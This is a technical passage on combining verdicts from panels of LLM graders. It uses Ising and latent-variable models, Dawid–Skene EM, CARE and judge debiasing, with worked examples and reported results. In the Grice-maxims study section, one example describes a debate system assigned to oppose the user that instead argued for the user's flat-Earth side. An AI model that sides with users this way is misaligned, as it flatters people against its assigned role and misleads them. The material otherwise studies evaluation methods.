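Panels A and B each have a single hidden cause with two values. The problem extends to every pairwise model, because any table of couplings is equivalent to a set of hidden causes acting on graders that otherwise vote independently.

The proof depends on an integral that Kruis and Maris credit to the mathematician Mark Kac. In one form it is

$$e^{x^2/2}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{x\theta}\,\frac{e^{-\theta^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,d\theta.$$

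The left side contains the square of $x$, while $x$ appears on the right only to the first power, multiplied by a new variable $\theta$. Suppose that all the couplings in an Ising model equal some positive number $J$. The coupling terms then add up to $\tfrac J2(\sum_i s_i)^2$, apart from a constant. Setting $x=\sqrt J\sum_i s_i$ in Kac's integral gives

$$P(s)\propto\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\theta^2/2}\prod_i e^{(h_i+\sqrt J\,\theta)s_i}\,d\theta.$$

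For any fixed $\theta$, this is a product with one factor per grader, so the votes are independent given $\theta$. Grader $i$ passes an item with probability

$$P(s_i=+1\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(h_i+\sqrt J\,\theta)}}.$$

Equal couplings among graders are therefore indistinguishable from a single hidden score for each item that every grader responds to. When the couplings are weak, the distribution of this score across items is close to a bell curve. When they are strong, the distribution has two peaks and the score begins to resemble a pass/fail label. For five graders without fields, the second peak appears once $J$ exceeds 0.2.

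Researchers who study educational tests know this as item response theory. There $\theta$ is a student's ability, and the answers to different questions are independent given that ability. In a grader panel, each piece of work corresponds to a student and each grader to a test question. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, review many links between network models and hidden-variable models. They recommend treating the two as complementary because they are closely related and in some cases statistically equivalent.

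The mathematics doesn't determine what $\theta$ represents. It could be the quality of the work, much as teachers interpret it as ability, but it could just as well be how long the answer is or how confident it sounds.

Unequal and negative couplings require more than one hidden score. Kruis and Maris arrange the couplings in a square table, whose diagonal has no effect on the probabilities because $s_i^2$ is always 1. They can therefore add a constant to the diagonal that is large enough to make every eigenvalue zero or positive. Kac's integral then gives one hidden score for each non-zero eigenvalue. In the earlier three-grader example, with couplings of 0.805, 0.805 and −0.168, adding 1.225 leaves two non-zero eigenvalues. The graders are conditionally independent given the two resulting hidden scores, which no two-valued label could achieve.

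Because the diagonal is arbitrary, the hidden scores are not unique. Different choices of diagonal can change which grader appears to respond to which score without changing the predicted votes. An analyst who converts couplings into hidden scores should therefore be careful about interpreting any one set of scores.

Kruis and Maris add a third reading, in which the selection of items makes independent votes correlated. Suppose two graders vote by tossing fair coins, and a developer then discards half of the items on which they disagree to clean the dataset. The graders now agree on two-thirds of the remaining items, which gives a coupling of 0.35. A benchmark whose makers removed "ambiguous" items this way would make graders look more closely coupled than they are.

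When graders vote separately, we already know that hidden causes are responsible for their correlated agreement. The equivalence means that we can't identify those causes from a table of couplings, however accurate it is. Lee's two models of the Supreme Court are a practical example of this ambiguity.

### Truth and bias in the same formula

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a related result (Proposition 1) for panels that respond to both the true label and a hidden factor. They use 0/1 coding. Given the label $y$ and the factor $z$, grader $j$ passes the item with probability $\sigma(\eta_j(y)+\lambda_jz)$, independently of the other graders, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The factor has a standard normal distribution and is independent of the label. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the change in the grader's log-odds of passing when $z$ rises by one standard deviation.

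Developers never see $z$, so the proof averages over it. Expanding the logarithm of each grader's probability for small loadings leaves a squared sum of votes in the exponent, as in Kac's integral. Given the label, the votes then approximately follow an Ising model in which the coupling between graders $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. In ±1 coding this becomes

$$W_{jk}\approx\tfrac14\lambda_j\lambda_k.$$

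At this order of approximation, the couplings are the same for good and bad items, as in the cosh formula. With several hidden factors, the products from each factor are summed.

Writing $b_i=\lambda_i/2$ and combining this with the earlier approximation gives

$$J_{ij}\approx a_ia_j+b_ib_j.$$

Truth and bias enter the coupling in the same form. If we swapped each $a_i$ with its $b_i$, so that the graders tracked the truth as strongly as they had followed the bias, the fitted couplings would not change.

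The approximation is good only when the hidden factor is weak. If two graders' votes would be fair coin tosses without the factor and both loadings are 0.4, a one-standard-deviation increase in the factor multiplies the odds of a pass by about 1.5. The approximation then gives a coupling of 0.040, and the exact value is 0.037. With loadings of 2, the same increase multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the approximation gives 1.0 when the exact value is 0.417.

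A strong factor also creates interactions among three or more votes, which a pairwise model leaves out. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, a skewed factor produces three-way interactions first, while one that follows a bell curve typically starts with four-way interactions. These interactions reflect the shape of the hidden cause, such as whether it has two values or varies smoothly. But the shape doesn't identify the cause, since panels A and B have identical interactions of every order because the impression in panel B has the same shape as the truth in panel A.

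### Causes that affect different graders

The best reply is that real graders differ. If truth and bias affect different graders to different degrees, the pattern of couplings may separate truth from bias.

Suppose a panel has seven graders, three of them from one company. The couplings among those three are 0.25, and all the others are 0.09. The natural interpretation is that every grader tracks the truth with $a=0.3$, which contributes 0.09 to each pair, and that the three related graders also share a bias with $b=0.4$, which adds 0.16 to the pairs among them. A developer could then give those three votes less weight without using any labels.

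This inference assumes that graders from different companies have nothing in common except the truth. If all seven also share a mild preference for polished writing, 0.05 of the 0.09 might come from the truth and 0.04 from the preference, with no change in any coupling. The method can detect habits that only some graders have, but it counts agreement from a habit they all share as agreement from the truth.

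The main worry with AI graders is bias shared by the whole panel, since models from different companies also make correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* concludes that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when the graders share a prompt.

Separating two causes that both affect every grader requires stronger assumptions. We can draw each grader as an arrow, with its truth tracking $a_i$ along one axis and its bias $b_i$ along the other. The approximate coupling between two graders, $a_ia_j+b_ib_j$, depends only on the lengths of their arrows and the angle between them. Rotating all the arrows together therefore changes no coupling, and a quarter turn swaps the roles of truth and bias.

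One way to fix the axes is to assume that one cause is stronger than the other and that the loadings are orthogonal, meaning that the products $a_ib_i$ add up to zero over the panel. But if every grader tracks the truth and also prefers polished work, every product is positive and the sum cannot be zero. Orthogonality would require the bias to push some graders towards passing an item and others towards failing it. Shared training is more likely to push them all the same way.

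Another way to tell shared truth from shared bias is to use patterns among three or more votes. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method without labels can recover hidden causes from scores if the loadings are orthogonal, or if the graders form three groups that are independent once all the hidden causes are fixed. The second condition can hold even when a bias affects the whole panel, as long as the model includes that bias. It fails when graders in different groups share another habit that the model omits.

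### Deciding which cause is the truth

Even if the votes separate the hidden causes perfectly, they don't show which cause is which. Suppose the votes reveal four equally common kinds of item, which graders pass 95%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the time. Two hidden causes, correctness and polish, could explain these rates. The 95% items would be correct and polished, and the 10% items would be neither. If the 70% items are correct but unpolished and the 40% items are polished but incorrect, correctness affects the graders' votes more than polish does. If it is the other way round, polish affects them more.

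A common remedy is to assume that most graders do better than chance, which resolves one ambiguity. With a single hidden label, reversing both the label and each grader's tendency to match it leaves the votes unchanged, so the votes can't be used to distinguish a panel that is right 80% of the time from one that is wrong 80% of the time. The assumption rules out the second panel.

The assumption can also rule out a cause that affects only a minority of the panel. In the example with seven graders, the habit three of them share can't be the truth, because then the other four would be guessing.

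Assuming that graders beat chance doesn't help with biases that affect everyone. In the example with four kinds of item, graders who care more about correctness are right 79% of the time, and those who care more about polish are still right 64% of the time. Panel B also satisfies the assumption, since each of its graders is right on 62% of items. Graders will beat chance if they follow any impression that matches the truth more often than not. Shared training will probably produce many such impressions, because a habit such as trusting confident answers would be unlikely to survive training if it were usually wrong.

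A stronger assumption, that each grader is right on at least 75% of items, would be more useful. If each grader in a panel like B also reads the impression with 80% reliability, the impression must match the truth on at least 92% of items, and a unanimous verdict would be right at least 91% of the time. But a developer needs labels for at least some items to know that a grader is this accurate.

Zhao and colleagues instead assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation among the graders. This assumption would favor the reading in which graders care more about correctness than polish. They suggest checking against a small set of human-rated items where the assumption might fail, which seems necessary for any panel whose members may have learned the same shortcut. If the shortcut influences the votes more than correctness does, it will be mistaken for quality.

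### When an assumption supplies the answer

A study of graders that compare two answers shows what happens when such an assumption is right and when it is wrong. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined a popular way to correct for a grader's preference for elaborate answers. The method gives answer $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ and a known score $x_i$ for elaboration, and models the probability that the grader prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

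$$\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big).$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the bias and $\kappa$ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding $\delta x_i$ to every quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves all probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine only the apparent quality $\theta_i+cx_i$, and no number of them can show how much of it is real. But they can determine $\kappa$, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

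Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real comparisons. Whatever value of $c$ they assumed, the best-fitting model had the same likelihood to four decimal places, and 26 times as much data made no difference. Software still returns an estimate of $c$ because the method assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated, so it treats any relation between elaboration and apparent quality as bias.

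They tested the correction on artificial answers whose quality they controlled and whose elaboration they assigned independently of quality, so the data satisfied the correction's assumption by design. For five inexpensive graders with a clear bias, it added 0.20 to 0.32 to the share of the five best answers that the method found. When they let quality and elaboration become correlated, the benefit shrank, and the correction became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. On existing benchmarks, it helped with LLMBar, where the worse answers are often superficially attractive, and hurt on SummEval and Nectar.

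Two remedies worked, and both use information from outside the original comparisons. One is to test the correction on a few answers with trusted labels and use it only if it improves the grader. With at least ten such answers, this test never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, although Xu and colleagues say their sample can only show that the true rate of wrong approvals is below about 6%.

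The other remedy is to show the grader a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality by design, so a consistent preference for one must be bias. The likelihood is no longer flat, and the data can determine $c$ without an assumption about how quality and elaboration are related. This works only if the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, which is easy to arrange when the added words have no content and harder when the elaboration makes the answer clearer.

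## What do couplings show once the true label is brought in?

A developer who has true labels for some items can add them to the pairwise model as another column of the vote table. The fitted model then separates how well each grader agrees with the true label from how closely the graders agree with one another. Without labels, a method has to infer both from the votes, and two papers from 2026 try to do this with extra assumptions.

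### The truth as one more spin

Physicists call each two-valued variable in an Ising model a spin. A panel of $n$ graders and the true label make $n+1$ spins, and the maximum-entropy model that matches all their means and pair averages is

$$P(s,y)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(h_0y+\sum_i h_is_i+\sum_i a_i\,y\,s_i+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

As in the previous section, $a_i$ is grader $i$'s coupling to the truth and $W_{ij}$ is the label-conditional coupling between graders $i$ and $j$. Fitting works as before, with the label treated like another grader's votes.

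The formula for one spin given all the others applies to the label too:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid s)}{P(y=-1\mid s)}=2h_0+2\sum_i a_is_i.$$

If this model is right, the best way to combine the votes is to weight each grader's vote by its coupling to the true label. Logistic regression of the label on the votes estimates the same weights directly.

An example with two graders shows how the couplings respond to shared mistakes. Each grader is right on 80% of items, good and bad items are equally common, and the pattern of mistakes is the same for both kinds of item.

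| Items both get wrong | Coupling to the truth, $a$ | Coupling between graders, $W$ | Odds after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.693 | 0 | 16 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.486 | 0.486 | 7 to 1 |
| 16% | 0.390 | 1.083 | 4.75 to 1 |

As shared mistakes become more common, $W$ rises and $a$ falls, although neither grader becomes less accurate. A grader's coupling to the truth measures what its vote adds to the other votes, so even an accurate grader can have a coupling of zero. Suppose grader 2 repeats grader 1's verdict on a random 90% of items and reverses it on the rest. Grader 2 is then right on 74% of items, but its coupling to the truth is exactly zero because it is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors.

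100 labelled items would be enough to show clearly that both couplings in the middle row are positive, since each would have a standard error of about 0.14.

### Three models and their voting rules

The extra-spin model assumes that two graders are equally coupled on good and bad items. That may be wrong. For example, a shortcut might lead graders to pass the same bad items while making no difference to good ones. The separate models for good and bad items that Balasubramanian and colleagues use allow for this. Their fields and couplings are $h_i^{+}$ and $W_{ij}^{+}$ for good items and $h_i^{-}$ and $W_{ij}^{-}$ for bad ones. If a share $\pi$ of items is good, Bayes' rule gives

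$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid s)}{P(y=-1\mid s)}=b+\sum_i\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big)s_i+\sum_{i<j}\big(W_{ij}^{+}-W_{ij}^{-}\big)s_is_j.$$

The constant $b$ combines $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ with the two normalising constants. The formula covers three models:

- Under **conditional independence**, all the couplings are zero. The last sum disappears, so the log-odds are linear in the votes, and each grader's weight depends only on its own error rates.
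- With **shared couplings**, $W_{ij}^{+}=W_{ij}^{-}$, so the last sum cancels and the log-odds are again linear. The weights are different, however, because they now allow for what the graders have in common. This is the same model as the one with the truth as an extra spin.
- With **label-dependent couplings**, the last sum remains and the log-odds are quadratic. The products of votes then carry evidence of their own, so it matters which graders agree.

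A small example shows what the quadratic terms can do. Two graders each pass 80% of good items, independently of each other. Each passes 20% of bad items, but because they share a shortcut, 15% of bad items pass both graders.

| Votes | Share of good items | Share of bad items | Odds that the item is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 64% | 15% | 4.3 to 1 |
| One passes | 32% | 10% | 3.2 to 1 |
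| Both fail | 4% | 75% | 1 to 19 |

A split vote is almost as strong evidence that an item is good as two passes are, because these graders seldom disagree about bad items. A weighted vote can't reproduce these odds, because it would have to put a split midway between the two unanimous verdicts on the logarithmic scale, at about 1 to 2.

### When assuming independence reverses the verdict

Balasubramanian and colleagues built a three-grader example with shared couplings in which the wrong model gives the wrong label with high confidence. Graders 1 and 3 tend to pass the same items, and grader 2 tends to pass the items they fail. Good and bad items are equally common. In the example, grader 1 fails an item that graders 2 and 3 pass.

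This pattern occurs on 0.483% of bad items and 0.019% of good ones, so the probability that the item is good is

$$\frac{0.000193}{0.000193+0.004825}\approx0.038.$$

A developer who assumes independence would instead multiply the three graders' separate pass and fail rates. Even with the correct rates, this gives

$$\frac{0.0702}{0.0702+0.0023}\approx0.968.$$

The table shows where the two calculations differ. Its last two columns give the factor by which the odds change when a grader's vote changes from fail to pass.

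| Grader | Passes good items | Passes bad items | Factor assuming independence | Factor in the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 91.5% | 0.036 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 38.3% | 2.8% | 22 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 25.5% | 98.0% | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Grader 2 passes far more good items than bad ones, so a pass from it, taken alone, is strong evidence that the item is good. But it passes good items mainly because graders 1 and 3 tend to fail them. Given their votes, a pass from grader 2 makes the item less likely to be good.

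The example is extreme. Graders 1 and 3 are worse than chance, right on only 18% and 14% of items, and the best rule is just to reverse grader 3's verdict. The pattern that produces the reversal occurs on one item in 400. Over all items, the correct model is right 86.3% of the time and the model that assumes independence 83.8%. A second example in the paper, with label-dependent couplings, has probabilities of 0.031 and 0.957, and graders 1 and 3 are again worse than chance.

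Graders that do better than chance can produce a milder reversal. Suppose two copies of one model, each right on 70% of items, pass an item, and an unrelated grader that is right on 75% fails it. The chance that the item is good comes out at 64% if the copies are counted separately and 44% if they are counted once.

### What happens in very large panels

Adding graders doesn't necessarily repair a rule that assumes independence. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for the Curie–Weiss model, in which every pair of graders has the same coupling:

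$$P(s\mid y)=\frac1{Z_y}\exp\Big(\frac{\beta_y}{2n}\big(\textstyle\sum_i s_i\big)^2\Big).$$

Let $M$ be the average of the $n$ votes. If $\beta_y$ is below 1, $M$ settles near zero as the panel grows. If $\beta_y$ is above 1, the panel forms a consensus, and $M$ settles near $m$ or $-m$, where $m$ is the positive solution of $m=\tanh(\beta_ym)$.

Theorem 1 assumes that $\beta_y$ is below 1 for bad items and above 1 for good ones. Each grader then passes half of the good items and half of the bad ones, so its vote alone carries no evidence. A rule that assumes independence can only guess the more common label. Its error rate $R_{\text{ind}}$ and the error rate $R^*$ of the best possible rule satisfy

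$$R_{\text{ind}}=\min(\pi,1-\pi)\ \text{for every } n,\qquad R^*\to0\ \text{as } n\to\infty.$$

The best rule is to pass an item when the graders agree strongly, whichever verdict they favour. With $\beta_y=2$ for good items, about 98% of a large panel would agree on a good item, either to pass it or to fail it, while the panel would split evenly on a bad one.

Theorem 2 makes the graders better than chance. It adds a fixed field towards fail on bad items and a weak field $c/n$ towards pass on good ones. The panel now reaches the right consensus on a share $p$ of good items and the wrong one on the rest, where

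$$p=\frac1{1+e^{-2cm}}.$$

Provided that the consensus on good items is stronger than the lean towards fail on bad ones, the error rates satisfy

$$R_{\text{ind}}\to\pi(1-p),\qquad R^*\to0.$$

One of the paper's simulations uses $\pi=0.7$, $\beta=2$ and $c=1.5$ for good items. In a very large panel, 94.7% of the good items would get a pass from about 98% of graders, and the other 5.3% would get a pass from only about 2%. A typical bad item would get a pass from about 16%. A rule that assumes the graders are independent has an error rate of 3.7%, because it rejects every good item that most graders fail. The best rule accepts an item that 98% of graders fail, because that many graders never fail a bad item.

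That advantage depends on graders reaching a wrong consensus under only one true label. Suppose that 98% of graders also passed 5.3% of the bad items, and that good and bad items were equally common. Either kind of item could then receive a near-unanimous pass. The best rule would be a majority vote, with an error rate of 5.3% however large the panel. Modelling the dependence would still correct the stated confidence but would not change any verdicts.

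Both theorems also compare rules that are given the parameters. Without labels, a developer would see one group of items that nearly all graders pass, one that nearly all fail and one that about 84% fail. The equal-coupling model puts the two near-unanimous groups under one label because a single value of $\beta$ can produce both. Without the equal-coupling assumption, a near-unanimous fail would more naturally suggest a bad item.

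A third theorem covers a model in which a normally distributed hidden factor replaces the couplings. In the limit of a very large panel, the best rule and the rule that assumes independence both compare the share of passes with a threshold, and only the thresholds differ. If good and bad items are equally common and the graders treat pass and fail symmetrically, the thresholds coincide and the best rule has no advantage.

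### Learning the model without labels

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to estimate observers' error rates. Their method alternates between estimating how likely each item is to be good and how often each grader is right.

Suppose the current probabilities that three items are good are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a grader passes only the first two. Its estimated pass rate on good items is $(0.9+0.6)/1.7$, or 88%. On bad items it is $(0.1+0.4)/1.3$, or 38%. Bayes' rule then uses the new rates for all the graders to update the items' probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the rates and probabilities stop changing.

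Balasubramanian and colleagues use the same cycle for their Ising models. In the expectation step, they calculate the probability that item $t$, with votes $s_t$, is good:

$$\gamma_t=\sigma\Big(\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln P(s_t\mid+1)-\ln P(s_t\mid-1)\Big).$$

The maximisation step sets $\pi$ to the average of the $\gamma_t$ and refits the fields and couplings by pseudo-likelihood. When the couplings depend on the label, the refit regresses each grader's votes on the other graders' votes twice, once with each item weighted by $\gamma_t$ and once by $1-\gamma_t$.

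Pseudo-likelihood is less suitable for the expectation step, though the paper suggests it as one option. It multiplies the probability of each vote given all the others, so it discounts shared evidence too heavily. For the two graders above that are both wrong on 10% of items, the exact odds after two passes are 7 to 1, but pseudo-likelihood gives

$$\Big(\frac{0.875}{0.5}\Big)^2\approx3.1.$$

For two identical graders it gives no evidence, because knowing one vote makes the other certain. With six graders there are only 64 vote patterns, so a developer can calculate the exact probabilities instead.

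EM can also stop at different answers from different starting points. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking whether the result is stable across random starts and whether its probabilities are accurate on a small labelled set.

### Six graders on three tasks

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested these methods with six graders: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. For the relevance task, the graders judged whether each of about 3,000 passages contained the answer to a question. The toxicity task used 4,000 online comments, and the summarisation task used 1,100 news summaries, about half of them with planted factual errors. The researchers ran EM on the votes for most of the items, without labels, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over 20 random splits.

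| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Shared couplings | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Label-dependent couplings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

On relevance and toxicity, most of the gain comes from couplings shared across labels. With shared couplings, the decision rule is still a weighted vote, so all of the improvement over weights that assume independence comes from better weights and a better threshold. Letting the couplings depend on the label adds another two to four percentage points.

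The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers tuned the methods' settings by hand for the best performance. If they judged performance by accuracy, the tuning required true labels, and a developer without labels could not repeat it. Six graders can also tie three to three, which a plain majority vote can't resolve but a weighted vote usually can. The comparison also leaves out the best single grader, which beat the panel on three of Kohli's four datasets.

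The labels may not have matched the graders' instructions either. In the summarisation task, the graders were asked whether a summary was comprehensive, concise, coherent and independent, whereas the labels depended on factual errors. A fluent summary with one false date could reasonably meet those criteria and still be labelled bad. In the toxicity task, half of the comments were ones that between a quarter and three-quarters of the human annotators had called toxic. The graders may therefore have shared some "errors" because they all followed the same instructions or because the labels were doubtful.

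### Counting what the votes can determine

Before trusting label-dependent couplings learned without labels, a developer can check whether the votes provide at least as many free pattern frequencies as the model has parameters. A panel of $n$ graders has $2^n-1$ free pattern frequencies. The model has $n$ fields and $n(n-1)/2$ couplings for each of the two labels, plus the share of good items, for a total of $n(n+1)+1$ parameters.

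| Graders | Free frequencies | Independence | Shared couplings | Label-dependent couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

With four graders, 15 frequencies cannot determine 21 parameters, even with unlimited data. EM would still return an answer, but that answer would depend partly on the starting point and any penalty on large couplings. By this count, five graders give just enough frequencies, and the six in the experiments give more than enough.

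Having enough frequencies is necessary but not sufficient. Four graders give 15 frequencies, and the model with shared couplings has 15 parameters. But if pass and fail are symmetric, so that every pattern is as common as its reverse, only seven of those frequencies are free, while the model still has four couplings to the truth and six between graders. Many different combinations of accuracy and shared habit would then produce the same table.

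The sample can also be too small to distinguish models that differ in principle. Five independent graders that follow a hidden label produce nearly the same votes as five graders with equal couplings and no label. A standard test with 80% power would need about 330 items to tell these two explanations apart if each grader matches the label 80% of the time, and roughly 15,000 if each matches it 65% of the time.

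Even a successful test would show only that some two-valued cause influenced the votes. In panel B of the previous section, that cause was a shared impression.

True labels remove the counting problem because each label has its own table of votes. With four graders, each table has 15 free frequencies from which to determine four fields and six couplings. Rare vote patterns can still make individual couplings uncertain, as they do without labels.

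### Why Kohli's weights did not help

Kohli found almost no benefit from changing the weights in a panel of nine, but didn't try fitting couplings within each label, which produced the larger gains in the Ising models of Balasubramanian and colleagues. Their results were largely similar for the method they both tried, weights that assume independence. These weights changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.8 percentage points in Kohli's tests and by between +1 and +3 in those of Balasubramanian and colleagues.

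Weights also matter much only when the graders in a panel differ. In simulations by Balasubramanian and colleagues, learned weights raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% with independent graders of very uneven quality, but only from 99.5% to 99.7% with uniformly good graders. Kohli's models had similar error rates on MNLI. If graders are about equally accurate and equally correlated, the best linear rule gives them nearly equal weights, however strong the correlation is. Only a different threshold or quadratic terms could then improve on a majority vote.

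The papers also measure success differently. Kohli measures how much of the gap to an imaginary panel of independent graders a method closes, so a method can beat majority voting by several points and still leave most of that gap open. Kohli argues that methods which model shared causes, such as *From Many Voices to One*, an earlier version of CARE, face the same limit, because a panel with about 2.2 effective votes can't yield a third independent perspective. But the effective number of votes describes how much the panel's average error varies, and it doesn't limit accuracy in general. In Theorem 1, the graders' errors are strongly correlated on good items, and the best rule is nearly perfect because it uses that correlation. It is still unknown whether real panels have such a helpful structure. Neither paper tested its methods on the other's votes.

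A smaller study had less success with modelling dependence. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) examined 4,000 responses from simulated debates. Six language models from three companies had graded the responses against the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation (quantity, quality, relation and manner). Miyaguchi and Johnston estimated each grader's accuracy from the votes with a method related to Dawid–Skene, using some simple rules about length and wording as extra voters. They then specified which voters were likely to be correlated, such as models from the same company.

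This brought the estimated accuracies slightly closer to the graders' official scores. The rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.41 for quantity, from 0.22 to 0.29 for quality, from 0.50 to 0.58 for relation and from 0.01 to 0.08 for manner. Miyaguchi and Johnston conclude that such a model can discount redundant agreement but can't supply information about the official standard if the votes don't contain it.

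In one of their examples, a debate about whether the Earth is flat, a system that was supposed to oppose the user argued for the user's side. The official annotators failed its response on all four maxims, but all six models passed it on all four. Because the six votes are identical, reweighting them cannot recover the right verdict.

### Separating quality from confounders

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, looks for hidden causes directly. It assumes that graders' scores reflect both the quality of the work and confounders, which are other features, such as length or formatting, that influence several graders at once. It also allows for direct links between some graders.

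One version, CARE-SVD, treats the scores and hidden causes as jointly normal. It starts with the inverse of the graders' covariance matrix, $\Theta=C^{-1}$, and splits it into two parts:

$$\Theta=S-L.$$

The matrix $S$ contains the direct links between graders, and $L$ contains the effect of the hidden causes. Mean-field inversion estimates couplings from the same inverse matrix, so the split implies

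$$J_{ij}\approx-\Theta_{ij}=L_{ij}-S_{ij}.$$

This resembles the earlier formula $J_{ij}\approx W_{ij}+a_ia_j$, which also has a direct part and a part from hidden causes. To separate the parts, CARE assumes $S$ has few non-zero entries and $L$ comes from a few causes. It fits both matrices with penalties that favour such solutions. It then treats the strongest pattern in $L$ as quality and weights the graders accordingly.

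CARE-Tensor, the other version, uses averages of triple products. It forms the three independent groups described in the previous section by dividing the graders so that no strong direct links run between groups. The averages can then determine the typical scores for each combination of causes, such as good and long, or bad and short.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 small graders, none with more than 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six datasets with numerical scores. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is relative to majority voting on one dataset. CARE-SVD's error was about 3% to 25% lower than that of the best alternative on each dataset.

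The results on pass/fail and preference tasks were more mixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "best earlier method" is the most accurate of seven alternatives, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best earlier method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
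| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat all the earlier methods on five of the six datasets. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three. Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote by 10.5 points on Summarize but fell 15 points below it on each of the PKU datasets. These results support modelling shared causes, but a developer would still need some labels to know which method to trust on a new task.

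Although CARE itself doesn't use labels, its results also depended on them because Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties by performance on a validation set containing 15% of the data.

To check whether the method separates quality from confounders, they added two humans and two simple programs to a panel of ten models. One program responded to length and the other to particular words. The strongest factor, which was supposed to represent quality, had large weights for several of the better models, moderate weights for the humans and small ones for the programs. The next factor's weight was mainly on the length program and one small model, Gemma-3-1B. The method therefore found a planted confounder that affected few raters. But the humans' weights on the strongest factor were only 0.34, compared with 0.80 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Phi-4-mini, so that factor may partly reflect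 tastes that the models share.

A confounder that affects most of the panel is harder to handle. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues made most of the scores depend only on the confounder. CARE-SVD's accuracy fell to chance as they strengthened the confounder, because the method misidentified the confounder as quality. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of the scores and used a small validation set to decide which of the recovered causes was quality.

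## Do pairs of votes determine how often a unanimous panel is wrong?

Pairs of votes do not determine how often a unanimous panel is wrong. Two panels can have the same accuracy and the same error correlation between every pair of graders, yet one can be wrong nearly six times as often as the other when all its graders agree. The difference depends on how difficulty varies from item to item.

### Two panels with the same pairs

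Suppose each item has its own probability $p$ of being judged correctly, which is the same for every grader, and the graders vote independently on each item. In panel C, $p$ is 0.95 on half of the items and 0.65 on the other half. In panel D, $p$ is 0.845 on 91.7% of items and 0.30 on the remaining 8.3%, which are misleading items that each grader is more likely to get wrong than right. Good and bad items are equally common at every level of difficulty.

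Graders in both panels are right 80% of the time on average. Their error correlation depends only on the mean $\bar p$ and the variance of $p$ across items:

$$\phi=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}=\frac{0.0225}{0.16}\approx0.141.$$

The variance is 0.0225 in both panels, so five graders have 3.2 effective votes in each. A pairwise model fitted to the errors uses only these averages, so both panels have the same model, with a coupling of 0.139 between every two graders. The table shows how often a given set of graders all get an item wrong.

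| Graders who are all wrong | Panel C | Panel D | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Three | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Four | 0.75% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Five | 0.26% | 1.4% | 0.78% |

Panels C and D differ once the votes of three graders are considered together. The difference comes from a higher-order interaction, which is a dependence among three or more votes that the pairs don't determine. All five graders are right on 44.5% of items in panel C and 39.5% in panel D, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 0.6% of the time in C and 3.4% in D. The pairwise model predicts 1.8% for both.

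For a panel of $n$ graders, the error rate of unanimous verdicts is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{unanimous})=\frac{E[(1-p)^n]}{E[p^n]+E[(1-p)^n]},$$

where $E$ is the average over items. Pairs determine the averages of $p$ and $p^2$, but with five graders the formula needs averages of fifth powers. Among panels of this type, the same pairs are compatible with any error rate from 0.4% to 8.3%. The worst case is a panel whose graders always get 3.4% of the items wrong and are right 82.8% of the time on the rest.

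The usual measure of fit can largely miss a poor prediction of how often the whole panel is wrong, because it averages over all patterns of right and wrong votes, and the pattern in which everyone is wrong is rare. By this entropy measure, which Lee and colleagues used for the Supreme Court, the pairwise model captures about 86% of the total correlation in the errors of either panel.

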